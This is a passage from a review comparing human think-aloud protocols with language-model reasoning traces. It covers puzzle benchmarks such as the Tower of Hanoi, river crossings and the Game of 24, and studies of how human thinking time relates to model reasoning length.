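Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* to test whether a model's internal activity shows when it is on the wrong track. They trained a tiny model on written searches for solutions to harder Countdown puzzles, with a special mark for each return to an earlier state. A simple statistical test on the model's internal activity could often predict whether a search would end in a correct answer. It did better than chance early in the trace, and near the end it could rank a successful trace above a failed one about 94% of the time. But when they shifted the activity in the direction associated with success, the model did not reliably solve more puzzles. The experiment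 therefore gives no sign that the model uses this information to decide when to turn back.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reasoning models mostly learn to search without anyone writing example searches for them. R1-Zero, for example, began to backtrack although DeepSeek had not shown it how. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, because it builds on the model's own successful attempts.

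Kanishk Gandhi, who had led the work on Stream of Search, tested an implication of this with another group in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025). They gave two small models of about the same size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, which both initially played poorly. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B ended up solving about 60% of puzzles, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Early in training, Qwen's answers had suddenly become longer and more accurate.

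To find out why, they had another language model look for four behaviors in the two models' answers. The examples below are invented, for a puzzle that asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4:

| Behavior | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against the goal | "30 + 25 = 55, which is too high" |
| Backtracking | Gives up an approach and tries another | "Adding those two won't work, so start again with 30 − 25" |
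| Subgoal setting | Picks an intermediate result to aim for | "First make 8 from three of the numbers" |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from the goal to what it requires | "32 is 4 × 8, so the other three numbers have to make 8" |

The last two examples lead to the same solution, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4, and a reader could easily label each one either way. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training another reasoning model, sorts steps into similar categories and needs explicit rules to keep them apart. For example, a failed check counts as verification, and only the change of direction after it counts as backtracking.

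Even before the training, Qwen showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. A Llama model more than twenty times as large showed them more often than the small Llama, but it still rarely backtracked.

The two small models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone proves little. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions containing particular behaviors, trained Llama briefly on them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. When the initial training used empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so writing more was not enough. Solutions that contained the behaviors but ended in wrong answers helped as much as correct ones. This is good evidence that the behaviors mattered, at least for small models on one puzzle.

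In a model that started with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining, the two closest to the methods of the General Problem Solver and the Logic Theorist. The resulting search was closer to trial and error with frequent checks, which may suit a puzzle where each attempt takes only a line of text. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of verification would fall at that point, although the model was presumably still comparing its results with the target.

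### Sorting a trace into stages

Mathematics problems don't have a list of legal moves, so researchers need another way to describe the traces. Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, had faced the same difficulty with people. He watched hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud, and divided their work into stages of reading the problem, analyzing it, planning, carrying out the plan, exploring and verifying. He later added monitoring, when solvers assess their own progress.

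Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, applied these stages to 15 models' responses to 100 problems, and added a stage for stating the answer. They labeled 7,067 sentences by hand, then had GPT-5 label all 410,991. On the sentences that people had also labeled, GPT-5 gave the same label 86% of the time. The table shows how four of the models divided their text, as percentages of the tokens they wrote:

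| Model | Analyze | Carry out | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B without reasoning | 13 | 66 | 1 | 3 | 2,649 |
| Qwen-3-32B with reasoning | 26 | 37 | 12 | 11 | 12,931 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 9,250 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 9,897 |

Qwen-3 mostly calculates when its reasoning mode is off, and writes about fifty times as much exploration when it is on. The traces typically start with analysis and exploration, then move to calculation, with verification increasing toward the end.

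The last model in the table is much smaller and learned by imitating R1's traces. It divides its text among the stages in almost the same proportions as R1, so these percentages describe a way of writing and can't measure mathematical ability. The order of the stages may be more informative. Exploration more often led to monitoring or further analysis in correct solutions, while in wrong ones the model more often went straight on to calculation or stopped. However, hard problems could cause both the wrong answers and the less frequent monitoring and analysis after exploration.

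Li and colleagues covered a thousand times more text than Newell did with S3's twenty-minute protocol, but they recorded much less about each step. The label "Explore" does not identify the state the model was in or the operator it tried, so nobody could use these labels to predict the model's next step, as Newell tried to do for S3. Using Schoenfeld's stages also does not settle whether models think as people do. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which describes another way of labeling traces, calls it debatable whether models are even meant to resemble human thinking.

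### The Tower of Hanoi and the river as tests

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles with exact rules, because a program can check every move and because models may have seen the questions in popular mathematics tests, or very similar ones, during training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a river crossing, swapping two rows of checkers, and rearranging stacks of blocks. It compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and had to list all its moves.

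On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with much less text. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both types failed completely beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed from about eight disks, which take 255. The river crossing was the jealous-husbands puzzle with actors and their agents in place of wives and husbands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, usually by the fourth of eleven crossings, although most students in the earlier experiments solved the similar puzzle with missionaries and cannibals.

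Two other results seemed especially damaging. The models wrote longer traces as puzzles got harder, but the traces became shorter again near the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of room left. The models also failed at about the same size as before when the prompt included the complete procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, even though they then only had to follow the procedure and no longer had to search.

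Shojaee and colleagues also extracted the candidate solutions from Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right answer early and then considered wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the right answer late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, it often settled on an early wrong answer and never found the right one. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

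*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, objected that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. That date is probably too early, since the General Problem Solver's work on the puzzle comes from Ernst's research in the 1960s. The article conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

### What the failures measured

The study's most serious error was in the river-crossing puzzle. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, so the models had received zero on puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases from a later version and replied that the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

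Not all models of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It had little trouble when the boat held two or four people, even with 100 pairs. With a boat for four, two pairs can always row over and one pair row back, which never separates anyone from their agent and moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The number of travelers is therefore a poor measure of a crossing's difficulty for models, as it was for people.

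It is less clear why the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen argued that they reached their output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and Claude and DeepSeek's models could write at most 64,000. This explains failure at 13 disks or more, but the models started to fail at seven or eight, where the list of moves takes less than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen had first put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step, but corrected this after readers objected. Lawsen then suggested that models cut their answers short on purpose, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

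Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models had made mistakes well before length became a problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached, and it still failed at around eight disks. When they had two copies of the model work together, the pair did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

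Lawsen's best evidence came from asking models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the full list of moves. Several models wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not show that a model can reason through the puzzle. But people also learn the recursive method from others, and we still say they know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. Once a solver has the method, writing out the long list of moves mostly tests accuracy.

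Small errors are enough to cause a collapse in such a test. Suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, whatever the size of the puzzle. The chance of a perfect solution is that probability multiplied by itself once for each move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
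| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorized solution would not help. Accuracy dropped sharply as the number of moves increased, as it would if small random errors accumulated.

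A solver who follows the method perfectly except for one slip in a hundred moves also collapses between five and eight disks. An abrupt collapse is therefore weaker evidence of pattern matching than it is often taken to be. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treated it as a sign of pattern matching because they expected a model that really follows a method to get worse gradually as puzzles grow.

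Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 with a setting that always picks the most probable next token, but it still failed, slightly earlier than before. That setting removes the randomness in choosing a token but not the errors in the network's calculations, so it doesn't exclude this explanation. A steady rate of small errors doesn't explain everything, though. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. Nor does any plausible rate of slips explain why a model goes wrong on the fourth of eleven river crossings. In that puzzle the model had to find the solution, and it couldn't.

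In November 2025, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, where both problems arise. The puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and the solver slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. It has 181,440 solvable arrangements, none more than 31 moves from the solution. The models tried 50 of these and could not write or run code. With one attempt per puzzle, GPT-5 with reasoning had the best result, solving 30% when its prompt contained worked examples of a search guided by how far the tiles were from their places. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and most of its other attempts ended in an illegal move. Further attempts with feedback on what had gone wrong raised some scores, including GPT-5's, but many of the successful runs were long and roundabout.

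In the next test, the models no longer had to work out which moves were legal. At each turn, the model received the current board, its previous move and a list of legal moves, and chose one from the list. None of the four models solved a single puzzle in up to 50 moves. They went in loops or made moves that brought them no closer to a solution. This suggests that the models were bad at choosing moves and not only at keeping track of the board. But the prompt left out earlier positions and any plan the model had made, so a model could not notice a loop longer than two moves. The models therefore lacked the written record that Stream of Search had shown to be so useful.

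### What newer models do

All of these failures occurred in models from 2025, and some had disappeared within a year. In tests that Utsho and colleagues published in April 2026, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable on river crossings at difficulty levels where the four other models often failed. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also solved Tower of Hanoi puzzles that the other models could not solve.

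*LongPuzzleBench* (September 2026) tested models on long visual puzzles that they had to solve by operating a computer. On a puzzle about sorting nuts onto bolts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much more direct than the human player. From the same position, it needed 65 changes, while the human needed 431 and started over 17 times. The human did better on a puzzle about unscrewing bolts, completing all eight hard levels, while no model completed more than four in any attempt.

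*LongPuzzleBench* attributes the difference to what counts as progress. A finished stack of nuts is visible and stays finished. In the unscrewing puzzle, a player has to keep holes free for later moves, and a free hole does not look like progress. People stall at the sixth river crossing for much the same reason, since the right move takes two travelers back. The comparison involves one human player, so it is better evidence about the puzzles than about people in general.

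GPT-6 Astra can also solve many puzzles without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it on a set of tasks, including several kinds of puzzle, that it had to answer immediately, and it scored close to the maximum. The paper roughly estimates that the model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Based on the trend up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models not to pass seven minutes until 2028. If a model solves such a puzzle by searching, the search happens inside the network and leaves no written trace.

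## Human and model steps compared, 2025 and 2026

Newell's analysis of one subject's twenty minutes filled 95 pages, and repeating that by hand for hundreds of people would have been impractical. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24. A language model did most of the analysis, turning each recording into a graph of the states the person visited. As far as the researchers know, this is the largest think-aloud experiment so far.

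Wurgaft and colleagues chose 200 puzzles and gave each person ten, from easy to hard, with three minutes for each. A program took the place of an experimenter saying "please talk". It checked every 20 seconds how much each person was talking and prompted anyone who had been too quiet. The researchers still dropped nearly a quarter of the 6,400 recordings, mostly because they contained nothing about the puzzle, and kept 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

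### From recordings to graphs

The idea goes back to Waterman and Newell's program PAS-I. *PAS-II* (Waterman and Newell, 1973) described an interactive successor that was not limited to one kind of problem, and demonstrated it on a short protocol from a letter puzzle. Wurgaft and colleagues think AI at the time was too weak for this work to go further.

Their own method uses speech recognition to transcribe the recording. A language model then turns the transcript into a short program that builds the graph. Each point in the graph is a state, and each line is a calculation. If the player names numbers to aim for, the graph gets a subgoal, which is a line running backward from 24. The table applies the method to an invented transcript for 4, 9, 10 and 13.

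| What the player says | What goes into the graph |
|---|---|
| "Four plus nine is thirteen, so ten and two thirteens. No." | A line from 4, 9, 10, 13 to 10, 13, 13 |
| "Maybe six times four." | A subgoal: a line backward from 24 to 4, 6 |
| "Ten minus four is six." | A line from 4, 9, 10, 13 to 6, 9, 13 |
| "Thirteen minus nine is four." | A line from 6, 9, 13 to 4, 6 |
| "That's it." | A line from 4, 6 to 24 |

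The software then checks each graph for wrong arithmetic and for numbers the player did not have, and sends faulty graphs back to the language model for correction, up to five times. Some remarks don't fit in the graph. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example of a player who says that the solution must involve some multiplication.

To test the method, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They compared graphs by counting the points and lines they would have to add, remove or change to turn one into another, relative to the graphs' size. For all seven language models, the graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the two humans' graphs matched each other, though the ranges of agreement overlapped substantially for the best three models. Wurgaft and colleagues used the graphs from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest errors.

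Hand coding 50 attempts took over eight hours, and at that pace all 4,947 would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded them in under two hours for $74. The savings are worthwhile for averages over thousands of attempts, but less so for explaining one person's solution step by step, as Newell wanted, because a few misplaced lines can change the whole account.

Researchers also still define the problem space. Newell worked out S3's space from what S3 talked about, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues fixed one space for everyone in advance. Using the same space lets them combine many people's searches, which Ohlsson had found no way to do with his protocols. But the graphs can't show that a player represented the puzzle differently, and they can't test whether people search at all, because the coding assumes that they do.

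### How people played the Game of 24

People tried addition most often, followed by multiplication and subtraction, and division much less often. They tried more calculations on the puzzles they failed than on those they solved. Wurgaft and colleagues compared people's paths with those of a program that made the same number of legal moves at random. Different people made the same sequences of two or three calculations far more often than the program repeated its own.

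Neglecting division hurt people's performance. They solved 20% of the puzzles that require division, compared with 59% of the others. A well-known example is 1, 3, 4, 6, whose only solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Among the people who failed these puzzles, 47% never tried division. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that failing to consider the right operation is a main reason for failure, but slightly more than half of those who failed did try division. Many of them may have got stuck later, since solving a puzzle like 1, 3, 4, 6 requires keeping a fraction in mind.

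People set subgoals in only 9% of attempts, and 58% of people never set one. Most subgoals were pairs of factors, such as 4 and 6. Only four pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, while many more add up to it, so factors are easier to aim for. People solved 65% of the puzzles on which they set one subgoal and 53% of those on which they set none. With more than one subgoal they solved 47%, which is not reliably different from the rate with none.

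This is only weak evidence for the General Problem Solver's method. A player may mention 6 × 4 because the puzzle makes it easy to see, so the subgoal may be a sign of an easy puzzle rather than the cause of success. When Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the analysis with graphs from two other language models, which made more coding errors, the patterns were weaker or not statistically reliable. The 9% also probably understates how often people think this way, since a player can look for factors without saying so.

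Another 60 people played without instructions to think aloud. They solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same puzzles. The difference could plausibly be chance. Thinking aloud slowed people from an average of 118 seconds to 125, but the puzzles that took longest were almost the same in both groups (a correlation of 0.95), as were the hardest ones. The result agrees with an earlier analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes how people perform, though a comparison group of 60 is too small to rule out a slight loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't test whether people's words reflect what they actually did.

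### Programs written from protocols

Newell wrote the rules behind S3's protocol by hand. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model attempt something similar for choices between gambles. Their data came from 72 people who each thought aloud before making 19 choices. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote programs to predict one person's choices, then tried to improve on the best program so far. They ran this once with the choices alone and once with the protocols added, and tested the programs on ten choices the model had not seen.

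Adding the protocol improved predictions for about 60% of the people, and the average improvement was reliable. For 69% of them, the best program also belonged to a different family. Many programs written from choices alone compared the values of the two gambles directly. With the protocols, the model often wrote programs that first transformed and combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

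Xie and colleagues conclude that protocols can reveal mechanisms that choices alone cannot, which is plausible because different programs can produce the same choices. But a language model may write a program from a different family on each run, even with the same data. Xie and colleagues repeated each search ten times and kept the best result, but they don't report how often the family changed between runs. Some of the 69% may therefore be random variation.

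### Coding reasoning traces the same way

A reasoning trace on the Game of 24 should be easier to code than speech, because the model usually writes out each calculation and the numbers left. But nobody appears to have published graphs of such traces and compared them with the human ones.

The closest work uses Schoenfeld's stages. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, labeled by hand 3,087 sentences from DeepSeek-R1's answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They also labeled whole paragraphs, because sentence labels alone would not show that R1 sometimes makes a plan while checking an answer. R1 often followed a plan with a calculation, and exploration with analysis. They describe this pattern as strongly aligned with human behavior, but they did not code any protocols from people. Neither did Li and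 colleagues when they applied the same stages to 15 models.

In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, reinforcement learning made subgoals rarer. Wurgaft and colleagues' players also mostly worked forward from the given numbers. But the two studies used different puzzles and defined subgoals differently, so the similarity is only suggestive.

### Twenty-eight elements of reasoning

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, did compare people and models on the same problems, though without recording the state at each step. They drew 28 elements of reasoning from research in cognitive science:

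| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence; building complex ideas from simple ones |
| Control of one's own reasoning | 5 | Self-awareness; managing goals; evaluating progress |
| Ways of organizing knowledge | 7 | As a sequence; as a hierarchy; by cause and effect |
| Operations | 12 | Selective attention, or picking out what is relevant; verification; backtracking; forward and backward chaining |

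OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the passages that contained each element and scored the whole record for that element: 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

The latest version of the study, revised in 2026, covers 192,212 traces from 18 models, including some on recordings and images. The comparison with people uses only 30 problems: ten arithmetic stories, ten everyday difficulties that call for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten case analyses with several reasonable answers. Li, Kargupta and colleagues collected 1,346 protocols from 236 people on these problems and one trace per problem from each of 15 models, 450 in all.

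Older summaries give different numbers and, in part, a different conclusion. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes the first version, which had 171,485 traces from 17 models and only 54 protocols. According to that article, people organized ideas in hierarchies, reasoned backward from the goal and used abstraction much more often than models did. In the larger sample, models score higher on all three: 0.90 against 0.34 for hierarchies, 0.46 against 0.35 for backward chaining, and 0.79 against 0.49 for abstraction. The extra protocols aren't the only cause of the reversal, because the researchers also changed the problems and the way they measured each element, but it does show that the first 54 were weak evidence.

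Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces. After an adjustment for the greater length of the models' traces, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in models. The clearest exceptions were self-awareness and awareness of the situation, which were somewhat more common in people.

These scores are hard to interpret because they compare speech with writing. Li, Kargupta and colleagues point out that people skip steps they know well when they talk. A higher score for models may mean only that models write down more of what they do. For the same reason, Li, Kargupta and colleagues consider the two exceptions especially notable.

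But the wording of the problems may partly explain the exceptions. In one problem, you feel hurt because a close friend takes a day or two to answer your texts, although the friend is attentive in person. One participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the two friends had different communication styles. The participant explained that "timely texting is important to me", while the model analyzed the friendship from the outside. GPT-4.1 labeled the participant's remarks as self-awareness. The guidelines define self-awareness as judging one's own knowledge and abilities, but GPT-4.1 seems to have applied the label here because the participant was talking about their feelings.

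### How failure shows

Some of the elements separate right answers from wrong ones in both groups. The table gives average scores out of 2, adjusted for length:

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Forward chaining | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Verification | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evaluating progress | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
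| Self-awareness | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

When people went wrong, their protocols became much less coherent. They also spent more of their effort controlling their own reasoning, 25% compared with 17% in successful protocols, and some said they were not good at this type of problem. The models' traces were almost as coherent when the answer was wrong, but the models checked their steps and progress much less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that language models produce consistent text by default, so a reader may not notice when the reasoning has failed.

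This matters to anyone who relies on traces to catch mistakes, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, GPT-4.1 also decided which answers were right, by comparing each with a reference answer. For problems with no answer to check, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, supplied the reference. A hesitant spoken answer could easily compare badly with polished prose, which would by itself create a link between incoherence and failure in people. Second, judging from the averages, the models got about four in five problems right, so the last column rests on only about 90 traces.

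Models and people also responded differently when problems became less clearly defined. From the arithmetic stories to the case analyses, the verification score fell by 0.76 in models and by 0.16 in people. Goal management fell by 0.38 in models and hardly changed in people. Li, Kargupta and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards answers a program can check, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning strengthens verification. Another reason may be that people verified little on any kind of problem, so their score had less room to fall.

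Researchers have paid little attention to some of these differences. Li, Kargupta and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models by the elements each one deliberately studied or built in:

| Element | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Awareness of the situation | 58% |
| Verification | 54% |
| Breaking a problem into parts | 52% |
| Reasoning in sequence | 46% |
| Goal management | 24% |
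| Self-awareness | 13% |
| Backward chaining | 9% |

Backward chaining, which the Logic Theorist used in 1956, ranks last among the 28 elements. These percentages don't represent the whole field, because the researchers searched separately for each element and took up to 100 papers from each search.

### Which step comes first

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also looked at the order of the elements. They linked the marked passages in each record, then traced the most common path and the path most strongly associated with right answers. Forward chaining came first in 45% of the models' traces on diagnosis problems, more often than any other element. The path associated with right answers started with selective attention. In the texting problem, that would mean noticing that the friend is slow only in writing before proposing an explanation.

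In the terms of the classic theory, the models started to search before they had settled on a problem space. The disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi had shown how much solving a problem depends on understanding it first. But the evidence that people and models differ in this respect is thin. The 45% comes from a large collection of problems that people never attempted. On the 30 problems that both groups attempted, the most common paths for case analyses were similar, and both had selective attention among their first three elements. On arithmetic stories, the successful path began with forward chaining for both people and models.

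Li, Kargupta and colleagues then tested whether models do better when they follow the successful path. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the path for each kind of problem into written instructions. The instructions for dilemmas run to about 1,200 words and begin by telling the model to isolate the values in conflict, then generate alternatives and choose a way to decide between them. The researchers gave 15 models 50 problems of each of 11 kinds. Each model had previously got half of its problems right.

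| Models, by ability | Change on all problems | Change on loosely defined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 points | +9.7 points |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | +0.8 |

The strongest models gained most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points. The smallest models did worse overall, perhaps because they couldn't follow a long plan and solve a problem at the same time. Li, Kargupta and colleagues infer that capable models have useful abilities that they don't use unless prompted.

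The gain on dilemmas is the least convincing result because a dilemma has no right answer to check. GPT-4.1 compared each response with one by Claude, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may have taught the models to write the balanced answers the judge preferred. Li, Kargupta and colleagues report no test with equally long instructions that put the elements in a different order, so it isn't clear that the order mattered. The gain of 5.9 points on well-defined problems, most of which have checkable answers, is better evidence that the instructions helped.

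All of these comparisons cover models whose traces researchers can read. When a model hides its reasoning, they can study only its final answer. Using Schoenfeld's stages, Li and colleagues found that exploration made up just 1% of the text in answers from OpenAI's o3-mini, about the same as for models without reasoning training.

### Imitating students

In the studies so far, the models solved problems in their own way. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a model could produce the kind of protocol a beginner would. They used 630 remarks that ten students made while working on chemistry calculations with tutoring software. They prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and write the student's next remark. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's earlier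 entries and the software's feedback.

GPT-4.1 wrote much more than the students, and its remarks followed much more smoothly from what came before. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began to set out the whole solution step by step. After another student decided to get the second hint, it explained how to find the amount of glucose from the amount of hydrogen. The extra information made its remarks slightly more similar to the students', but also even longer and smoother.

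GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often the students would succeed. They got about 36% of the steps right, but its predictions averaged 69% when it was given only the previous remark and 83% when it also had the extra information. It did little better than guessing at telling right steps from wrong ones. Given one of each, it would have rated the right one as more likely 53% of the time with only the previous remark and 57% with the extra information. A much smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same tendencies.

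Borchers and colleagues think the models write like experts because they learned from textbooks and worked solutions, which leave out hesitation and mistakes. Training on real protocols might produce better imitations of students, much as training on searches with wrong turns helped Gandhi and colleagues' models, but Borchers and colleagues tested only simple prompts, one remark at a time, in one subject. Part of the gap also comes from the setting, because a student who has just typed a number into the software has no reason to say it aloud, while a model has to put everything in its text.

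## Human thinking time and model reasoning length, 2025 and 2026

If people solve problems by search, a problem that takes more steps should take more time. At Simon and Newell's rate of ten new states a minute, someone who has to visit 30 states needs about three minutes. Response time is therefore a rough measure of the length of a search, even when the solver says nothing. It is rough because some steps take longer than others, as they did in the disguised versions of the Tower of Hanoi, and because it includes the time spent reading the problem and entering the answer.

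Prystawski and Goodman, in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, used a task whose number of steps they knew in advance. They analyzed data from 162 people who had learned how five lights on a machine were linked in a chain. Neighboring lights either always matched or always differed. People then predicted one light from another, including pairs they had never seen together. Those with no time limit took about 1.7 seconds longer when the lights were not neighbors, and made more mistakes the farther apart the lights were. But they did not take reliably longer for lights three or four places apart than for lights two places apart, so the times only partly support the idea that each step takes a fixed amount of time.

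Half of the people had only five seconds for each prediction. Prystawski and Goodman expected them to do especially badly on distant lights, because they would have no time to reason, but their accuracy fell by a similar amount at every distance, as if they had gone through the same steps less carefully. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will be right about lights two places apart 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because two mistakes cancel out.

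A model's running time depends mostly on its hardware, so researchers count the tokens in its reasoning trace instead. The network does one round of calculation for each token. If the trace records a search, harder problems should produce longer traces.

### Seven kinds of problem

Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared human thinking time with model reasoning length in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025). They gave DeepSeek-R1 and human volunteers the same problems from seven tasks. The counts below come from Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), which used six of those tasks. The examples are invented.

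| Task | Example | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 47 + 38 | 84 | 60, for both kinds of arithmetic |
| Arithmetic in words | Forty-seven plus thirty-eight | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | All A are B, and all B are C. Are all A C? | 32 | 24 |
| Formal logic | Can these three statements all be true? | 20 | 84 |
| Relations | Ann is taller than Bo, and Bo is taller than Cy. Is Ann taller than Cy? | 84 | 310 |
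| Intuitive judgment | A short story and a question about what caused the outcome | 144 | 58 |
| ARC | Colored grids showing a change, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid | | |

Within each task, R1 tended to write more on the problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. A correlation of 0.57 means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average time and average length was 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models. De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other reasoning models.

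The 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds because it rests on only seven points and the tasks differ greatly in how much there is to take in. A story or a set of grids takes longer to read than a sum, regardless of the reasoning that follows.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, dealt with reading time directly. Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for an observation. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something look like part of the act. The solver decides whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose this task because an item's logical form doesn't show how hard it is, whereas a model might learn that certain syllogisms usually need long answers.

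The 120 participants each answered 40 of 160 items. Response times depended strongly on the length of the text, so Arthur removed that effect statistically. The remaining correlations between response time and reasoning length ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model prompted to think step by step, reached 0.20. The difference between this and R1's 0.33 was not statistically reliable, so some of the match seems to come from how language models write in general rather than from reasoning training. Running a model many times with some randomness and averaging the lengths improved the match, from 0.41 to 0.55 for one of OpenAI's open models.

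People and models also tended to miss the same items. People got 82.5% right on the items that R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% on those it missed, which is below chance. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning and had not memorized the answers. Doubtful official answers could also explain the result, since people would do no worse than chance by guessing.

### Choosing between two posts

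All seven PNAS tasks resemble the problems with checkable answers that developers use to train reasoning models. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) used a task with no correct answer. He showed each of 1,854 people 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a policy on hate speech. Six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same pairs.

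Davidson set the difficulty in advance, which makes this a better test than one that infers difficulty from how long people take. When only one of the two posts contains a racist slur, a person can choose on that basis alone. When both contain the same slur, the person has to weigh the topic, the replies and other details. People took 31% longer when the slurs matched, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

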